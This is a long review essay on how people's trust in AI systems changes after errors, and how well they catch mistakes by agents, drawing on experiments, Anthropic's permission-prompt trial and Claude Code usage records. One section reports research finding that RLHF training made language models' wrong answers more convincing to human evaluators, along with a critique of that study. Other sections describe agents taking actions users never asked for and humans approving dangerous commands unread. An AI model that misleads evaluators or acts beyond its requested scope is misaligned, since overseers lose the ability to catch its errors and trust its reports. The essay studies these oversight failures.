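The evidence better supports the claim that early errors reduce reliance more, at least when users have little control over how to use the output. Whether the reduction outlasts a single session is much less certain, because the evidence that it does comes mainly from Kim and colleagues. To settle the question, researchers would need to let people stop using a system and start again over several weeks, and to measure trust after the same number of successes in every group.

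People commonly recover after an isolated error if they keep seeing good results. The evidence on gradual decline comes from a single set of experiments with simple images, but it suggests that when an agent gradually gets worse, people can become less trusting without becoming more careful.

The buyer more likely gave up on the invoice agent because of the kind of error it made than because of the error's timing. The agent filed printer paper under "livestock", a mistake no person in her office would make. The error came late, and these experiments suggest that late errors reduce reliance only briefly.

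## Experiments on easy-task, unhumanlike and confident errors

The invoice agent's "livestock" label was a mistake on an easy task. Researchers have tested whether errors like this reduce reliance on an AI system more than errors on hard tasks or errors that a person might make. People seem to infer more from such errors, but the effect on their behavior varies a lot and may disappear when they can see the system's whole record.

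### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on reactions to an algorithm's errors didn't distinguish between easy and hard tasks. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a human. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

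The result is disuse, which can be harmful. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors. The same paper found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that an error's timing mattered less when users had more control. But the double standard does not always appear. In Herold and colleagues' experiment, bad results made people less willing to use AI and human forecasters to a similar extent.

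According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found in 2006 that people distrust an automated detector, and underestimate its reliability, when it fails on images that look easy to them. Misses and false alarms on easy images had similar effects on trust. Many other experiments found that false alarms reduced trust more than misses did, but most of those used difficult detection tasks, in which a miss is harder to recognise.

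### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that failure on an easy task counts for more because people judge AI the way they judge each other. In their model, people assume that every solver has a single level of ability and every task a level of difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners use models of this kind to score standardised tests.

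The person also assumes that what is difficult for humans is difficult for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection and write it as:

perceived AI difficulty = λδᴴ + (1 − λ)δᴬ

Here δᴴ is the task's difficulty for humans, δᴬ is its true difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection. A person judges the AI's difficulty entirely by human difficulty when λ is 1 and sees it correctly when λ is 0.

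For example, suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong solvers succeed on 96% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while weak solvers succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones.

| What the person sees | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Failure on an easy task | 17% | 27% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 33% |
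| Success on an easy task | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 50% |

Failing an easy task suggests low ability more strongly than failing a hard one, because strong solvers rarely fail easy tasks. This reasoning works for people, but it misleads when an AI fails easy and hard tasks equally often.

Dreyfuss and Raux used the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It solved 82% of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, compared with 67% for human participants, and failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans. That model is long out of date, but the experiment only required an AI whose failures did not follow the human pattern.

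The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. In the next stage, participants predicted ChatGPT's success on a hard problem, learned how it had done on a different problem, and then revised their prediction.

When ChatGPT failed an easy problem, participants lowered their predictions more than when it failed a hard one, but the difference was modest. The drop was 0.076 points smaller for each additional percentage point of people who got the problem wrong. In this part of the experiment, 9% of people got the typical easy problem wrong and 77% got the typical hard one wrong, so the drops differed by about 5 points. Difficulty mattered more after successes, where the corresponding gap was about 13 points.

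One explanation Dreyfuss and Raux consider is that participants were predicting performance on a hard problem, so a failure on another hard problem was also direct evidence about it. If so, a failure on an easy problem might do more to lower people's expectations about easy work.

Another group made the same predictions about a human test-taker. The difficulty of a failed problem affected their predictions about twice as much as it did in the AI group, although this difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people judge an AI more harshly than a person for failing at something easy.

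#### Using AI for everything or nothing

Projection can also cause misuse. Someone who thinks of ability as a single trait and sees an AI beat humans at hard tasks will conclude that it beats them at easy tasks too. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people who project fully never settle on using the AI for just one type of task, but use it for everything or for nothing. Using it for nothing can last indefinitely because of the hot stove effect, in which people who avoid the AI don't get the new evidence that could change their minds.

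To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 problems to either an AI or a human and see the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. Some participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and seemed to type its answers. For others, the researchers described the AI as a black box and avoided describing it in human terms.

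In the final decision, 34% of people with Morgan chose the AI for both types of problem, and 55% chose the best policy. Among those with the black box, the shares were 15% and 73%. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced overuse but did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems were hard for humans. The evidence that a humanlike presentation encourages overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing it leads people to choose the best policy.

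### Unhumanlike answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. When it misunderstands a question, it gives a good answer to a different one. The experiment varied how unhumanlike these misunderstandings were, not how difficult the questions were.

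The participants, 905 current or expecting parents, each read five real exchanges, in which the first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. In those last two answers, half of the participants saw misunderstandings that other parents had judged relatively reasonable, and the rest saw less reasonable but equally useless ones. For example, when a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on brands of baby food.

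Participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more after the less reasonable mistakes than after the more reasonable ones, and their trust in it fell 75% more. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. These are only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is much better evidence. Participants also saw the useless answers immediately before choosing, and the gap might have narrowed after a few more good answers.

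The mistakes that drove more people away were probably the less dangerous ones. Someone looking for a car seat won't act on advice about baby food, but a hurried reader might mistake advice about installing a car seat for an answer to their question. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, because the researchers urged everyone to read the answers carefully.

Participants may also have been acting reasonably. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, but someone who has seen only five of them has little basis for judging Dewey except how a person would have answered. Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether projection is a bias, because a familiar starting point may help people learn faster even when it is partly wrong.

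### When people see the whole record

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones, but found no clear difference. Their 577 participants predicted whether an AI tool would succeed at each of ten diagrams, then saw a summary that included its error rate. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and wrote a prompt. Under this rule, the best bid is what the chance is worth to the bidder, which is 30 cents for someone who thinks success is 60% likely and cares only about average earnings.

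| What participants saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error in ten | $0.27 |
| Three errors in ten | $0.24 |
| Five errors in ten | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy tasks | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard tasks | $0.25 |

The number of errors had a statistically significant effect on bids, but whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks did not. The gap between easy and hard was about 1 cent before rounding, with a standard error of 1 cent. Bids also responded weakly to the error rate. A rise from 10% to 50% lowers the expected value of a 50-cent reward by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. This may be partly because success also depended on participants' own prompts.

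Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two properties of a jagged frontier: alignment, which is how well the tool's successes and failures match what the user expected, and clarity, which is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. In the diagram experiment, failures on the simplest diagrams were less expected than failures on the most complex ones, but both patterns were about equally easy to spot. If clarity matters more than alignment, bids should be similar for both patterns, and they were. The experiment did not vary clarity, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

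#### Do the two studies conflict?

The results are more compatible than they look. In Dreyfuss and Raux's laboratory experiment, a failure on an easy task lowered predictions by only about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, that difference is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of about 5 cents, so they could easily have missed an effect half that size.

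Participants in the diagram experiment also saw ten results rather than one. Those who saw the tool fail the easy tasks also saw it succeed on the hard ones, which is a good sign about its ability. In the earlier example, a solver who gets only the hard task right has the same 37.5% chance of being strong as one who gets only the easy task right. This is because the example follows the Rasch model, the simplest model of test scores, in which estimates of ability depend only on the total number of correct answers. Someone who projected human difficulty completely might therefore have bid the same in both conditions.

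The summary probably had the same effect because it drew attention to the total. Herold and colleagues also found that people mostly count errors when the record is in front of them. The buyer already had about two hundred correct invoices, but nobody had put that figure next to the livestock label.

Beliefs and bids may also respond differently. Anthis and colleagues asked participants before and after the experiment how useful they found AI, with items such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Errors on easy tasks had a worse effect on these answers than errors on hard tasks (one-sided p = 0.036), but a two-sided test would not have reached the usual threshold.

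Familiarity with AI may matter too. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors, while the others did not. This comparison was exploratory, so a new experiment would need to confirm the result. People who follow AI may already expect it to fail at some simple things, which would explain the difference.

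### Implausible misses

Müller compared errors that a person might make with errors that a person would not. In the first of three experiments, 33 people watched sequences of images in which a simulated AI highlighted people near railway tracks, and rated how well it had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI detected everyone, 66.2 when it missed somebody who was hard to make out, and 53.9 when it missed somebody in plain sight. Missing a person who was hard to make out therefore lowered the rating by about 29 points, and missing one in plain sight lowered it by only about 12 more.

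The danger to the missed person affected ratings more than the plausibility of the miss did. Among plausible misses, the average rating was 36.3 when the person was on the tracks close to the train, but 81.9 when they were far away and out of its path. The instructions had said that the AI could only detect people, not assess danger. Danger may also account for some of the 12-point gap, because the people the AI missed in plain sight tended to be closer to the train. When the person was on the tracks close to the train, implausible misses received higher ratings than plausible ones (44.9 versus 36.3).

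Participants also rated a whole sequence lower than its individual images. When the AI missed a person in plain sight, the ten images averaged 69.0 when rated separately, while the sequence averaged 53.9. A miss in three of the ten images lowered the rating about as much as a miss in all ten. One bad stretch can therefore dominate someone's overall impression, even if they saw the good stretches just as clearly.

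In the second experiment, people rated the AI higher when it raised false alarms (78.8) than when it missed people (65.3). This was only true when the missed person or the falsely highlighted object was close to the train. Participants in all three experiments saw the original image beside the AI's version and had no other work to do. The ratings therefore show how people judge errors they have probably noticed, but not how much they would rely on the system.

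### Confident errors

An error can also be surprising because the system expressed confidence in its answer. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

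Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time and expressed more confidence when it was right. For one group, however, it got questions 11 to 15 all wrong while stating a confidence of 70% to 100%. This group bet an average of 5 cents and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only normal questions.

In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. One error had a small effect that could be due to chance. The drop in bets grew with the number of errors up to around five, and was no larger after seven or nine. People who had seen five errors still bet only 5.3 cents over the last 20 questions, compared with 6.8 for people who had seen none. By then they were judging the AI's answers almost as well as that group (90% correct against 92%). They had relearned how to interpret its confidence but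 were still reluctant to bet on their judgement, so they earned less.

These results don't isolate the effect of confidence, because the five confident errors were also five errors in a row. A fairer comparison would use five wrong answers with low confidence. Some indirect evidence comes from a third group, for whom the AI got questions 11 to 15 right but stated a confidence of only 10% to 40%. This group also bet less than the group with normal questions, though the effect was smaller than after confident errors. They then earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the normal group. Misleading confidence therefore seems to do some harm even when the answers are right.

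Later work on stated confidence supports this. Li and Steyvers's participants, who also learned the truth every time, reacted more strongly to an overconfident AI's errors than to its successes. Without feedback, confidence can hide an error, as it did in Park and colleagues' study. People are thus less likely to notice a confident error, but it probably damages their trust more when they do. Users who seldom learn the truth will mostly miss these errors, and may trust an overconfident agent more than they should.

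### How beliefs carry over between tasks

People also apply what they learn from one kind of task to others. In another version of the betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants distinguished between the two types, but bets on the second still fell more than half as much as bets on the first.

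*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured the carry-over directly. Its 240 participants did ten items each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in varying orders. They either answered each item themselves or let a simulated AI answer, the same one for all three tasks, and then saw the correct answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants regularly estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

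When someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no further effect once Biswas and colleagues took the person's own estimate into account. People delegated more to the AI when they thought it was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves.

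Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response, but that standard is too strict. Someone who doesn't know how an AI's abilities relate has reason to partly base their expectations for one task on its record on another. People seem to consider how similar the tasks are. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, Vafa and colleagues found that people use a language model's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature.

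Within each task, participants updated too little. Biswas and colleagues compared them with the Beta model, with equal weights for successes and failures:

change in belief after item t = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The constant n₀ measures how firm the person's initial belief was. The researchers calculated it from what people said they would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. Actual changes in belief were in the right direction but only about half as large as the formula implies.

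This can be reconciled with algorithm aversion, in which people appear to overreact to errors, if a small change in belief is enough to change a decision. Someone who thinks an algorithm and a human forecaster are almost equally good may switch to the human after the algorithm makes one error, even if that error barely lowers their estimate of the algorithm. Gao and Lee's threshold for switching to manual control has the same effect.

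Mistrust can spread to systems that made no errors. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Similarly, an absurd label from an invoice agent could make people at a company less willing to use its other agents, however well those agents have performed.

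## Experiments with agents: silent defects, visible failures and rare dangerous actions

In most of the experiments so far, participants learned whether the system had been right. People who oversee an agent usually have to find its errors themselves, and they can miss one for two reasons. A hidden error is one that they don't recognise even when they look at the work. An unattended error is one that they would recognise but never look at. If a is the share of errors that a person looks at, and r is the share of those that they recognise, then:

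detection rate = a × r

A reviewer can have a detection rate of 20% either by looking at all the work but recognising only a fifth of the errors, or by being able to recognise every error but looking at only a fifth of the work. Checking more of the work would help only in the second case.

### Silent defects in code

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write small functions. Each person did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and failed visibly on the third.

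Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs, question the agent, and run automatic checks. The code had to pass these checks before they could move on. Code with a silent defect passed from the start, while code with a visible failure did not and came with a comment explaining the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

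Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), excluding one task that produced no usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One of the defects was in a function that calculated how much each gym or club member owed. It was supposed to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds too. If a member was charged 40 and then refunded 40, the code returned 40 instead of 0. A participant who tested only a charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 would get the correct total, 40, and miss the defect. To find it, they would have to test a refund or read the code closely.

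Nine of the 12 people who had the refund defect in the billing function resolved it. Only one of 12 resolved the defect in a function meant to merge overlapping class times, which also merged classes that began exactly when the previous one ended. The second defect was much harder to find, perhaps because a tester has to think of trying back-to-back classes, whereas refunds are part of the billing function's stated purpose. Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

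Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got on each silent-defect task:

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
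| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Few of these misses happened because people did no checking. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks and resolved 43% of the defects in those tasks. Had they done so in the other six with the same success rate, they would have resolved about 31 defects instead of 28. The 23 tasks with only generic checks are harder to classify, because someone who asks the agent to "check" its code is making an effort but may never look at the part that is wrong.

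Whether a defect is hidden also depends on the user's programming skill. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent on average 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two groups of tasks, but participants spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A record of a reviewer's activity would therefore be a poor guide to how well they reviewed.

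Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice probably explains some of this improvement. Knowing what kind of error to expect may also have helped, since Mittal and colleagues found that users who had experienced a kind of agent failure considered it easier to notice. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.2 in the first round to 4.1 in the second.

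### After a visible failure

Seeing a visible failure first did not seem to affect how many silent defects participants resolved overall. They resolved 40% when the visible failure had come earlier in the same round and 39% when it came later. This comparison is imperfect because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round. A visible failure may still make some people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully, as it did for the interviewee whose AI cited a nonexistent article.

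The effect may have been real but brief. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it remained significant when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

But the 11 tasks came from only six people, who did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds. The result would look the same if those six happened to be weaker at finding defects. One more success would have raised their rate from 9% to 18%, and Fisher's exact test would then give p = 0.14. The published figures are also inconsistent by one success, since the two groups add up to 13 resolved defects after a visible failure, while the overall rate of 40% corresponds to 14.

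The drop would also be surprisingly fast. In the earlier running-average example, one success closed only a tenth of the gap between a person's trust and full trust. Vigilance may fade faster than trust recovers, but six people are too few to show this, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

### When the process looks reasonable

Much of the work people give to agents has no automatic tests, so people may judge it by how the agent did it. Many agents display a trace, which records their steps and the reasons they gave for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

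In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

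The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace of a finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

When explaining why they had accepted a wrong answer, half of the participants said at least once that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong. The invoice agent looked up the supplier, retrieved its bank details and sent the payment, just as the bookkeeper would have done, but the bank details came from an outdated record. Unless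 the trace showed that, it would look the same as the trace of a correct payment.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard interface | New interface |
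|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they recognised an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point difference in accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. Judging by the published averages, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, and the difference arose because they also rejected two right answers with the standard one. The new interface made people faster and more confident but did not help them find more errors.

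The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved in finding errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error only just excludes it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues plausibly suggest that the green ticks in the list of requirements may have added to people's confidence. The researchers wrote the list by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it, even when it had not.

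These errors were mostly hidden. The participants' only job was to judge the answer, and they could use the web freely. Many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, so the detection rate could well be lower in ordinary use.

Explanations of code can also raise confidence without making people more accurate. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-generated assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition does not hold. In one of the paper's examples, the assertion checks a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion should avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal numbers, so it can raise an error when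 a list contains the same number twice, even though the function is right.

Programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Plain-English explanations did not improve their accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate with flawed explanations than with precise ones, but more confident with flawed explanations than with none (4.25 against 3.99). They judged only one short assertion at a time, so inattention probably does not explain most of their mistakes.

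Watching an agent live creates different difficulties from reading its trace afterwards. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) studied people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Supervision helped avoid some of these traps, but it narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

### One dangerous command

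Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. The user can approve or block it, and a dangerous command may be easy to recognise for anyone who reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether people notice dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

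The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated classifier designed to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

If the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic describes, r was close to 1, nearly all of the misses were unattended errors, and the testers properly read only about one prompt in seven. In the coding experiment, by contrast, participants did extra checks on 92% of the silent-defect tasks but resolved only 43% of the defects they checked for.

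Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, and the prevalence effect may have contributed, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. But testers who approved prompts without reading them may have got through more prompts, so part of the fall may reflect differences between testers. The automated check's block rate did not change with session length.

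#### How far people and the check overlap

A company might hope that a person will catch what an automated check misses. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from the totals:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
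| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, testers would have blocked the same share of the 116 commands that it allowed as they did of all commands:

116 × 143 / 1,053 ≈ 16

They blocked 6. Their block rate was 14.6% for commands that the check caught but only 5.2% for those it missed. If every tester had seen a different command, a shortfall this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

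The most likely explanation is that some commands looked less dangerous than others, both to people and to the classifier, but Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two that almost everyone missed could explain the whole shortfall.

Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the share would still have risen only to 90.5%. The overlap in misses therefore matters less than how few commands the testers blocked. Reviewers who blocked 60% of commands, independently of the check, would have caught about 70 of the 116 it missed.

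#### How much weight the trial can bear

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. People protecting their own files might be more careful. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and that usually makes people more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the trial to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. It argues in the announcement that the change lets the agent work for longer without interruption. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the trial, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people miss dangerous commands in long runs of prompts than that the check is a good replacement for human review. Anthropic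 still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked these seven actions 60% of the time.

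Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the sessions took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions should have been blocked. Any of these differences from Anthropic's trial could explain the higher rate. The participants seem to have read the prompts, since 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

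Many of the approvals in Yan's experiment were probably deliberate. For another group, an AI model screened the actions first, so participants were asked about only ten, including all seven that went too far. They still blocked only 54% of those seven. If inattention had been the main problem, a shorter list made up mostly of unrequested actions should have helped. More likely, some people didn't mind an agent buying $12 of travel insurance they hadn't asked for, though Yan counts approving it as a failure to block overreach.

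People who read a permission prompt can also miss the danger, because the prompt may not show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and identifies problems with user review in 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The user would have to open the script to see the problem.

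### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Training can also affect how many of a model's errors are hidden. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, often using a second model that imitates their ratings. Raters mark down only the errors they notice, so a wrong answer that looks right gets a high score. Training may therefore remove visible failures while leaving silent defects in place or even adding more.

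Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small language models, now long out of date. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They did not know whether the model had produced the output before or after the training.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
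|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings specific to the task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, with general ratings of chatbots | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

The training made the models' errors harder to detect. It barely improved their actual accuracy, and the evaluators made no less effort afterwards. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

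Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the original benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to depend more on tests.

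Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The model that supplied the ratings did not see the passages at all. The trained model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, even though it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

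Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for questions with general ratings, using the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the ratings no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, as they had in the original set-up. They did not rerun the programming experiment, whose code had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. The length limit may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

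Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators either. Wen and colleagues' results therefore still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that people then miss more of its errors even when they try just as hard. But the results are poor evidence of how often this happens when the model has enough information to find the right answer. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that production systems trained on user feedback have misled people.

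## Usage records of deployed agents

Most experiments with agents last a single session, and participants rarely have anything of their own at stake. Companies that sell agents have records of people using them for real work over months. These records show reliance directly, because they include what people approved, when they interrupted the agent and how often they let it run without asking for approval. But they seldom show whether the agent was right, so researchers can't use them to calculate rates of over-reliance or under-reliance.

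### More autonomy and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked permission for each action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 past sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

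Anthropic's explanation is that people learn to supervise agents more effectively. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People may instead come to trust the agent after many sessions without a visible problem, and then check it less than they should. Interruptions could still rise, because people who have switched off the approval prompts can object only by interrupting.

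A higher interruption rate among experienced users could mean that they notice a larger share of the agent's errors, or that the agent makes more errors because they set it harder tasks. Suppose users interrupt only when they notice an error, and the interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% of turns as they gain experience. If the agent errs in 10% of turns throughout, the share of errors they notice has risen from 50% to 90%. But if experienced users set harder tasks and the agent errs in 18% of their turns, they still notice 50% of errors.

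Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

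#### Changing users, tasks and models

New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so they were probably unlike casual users from the start.

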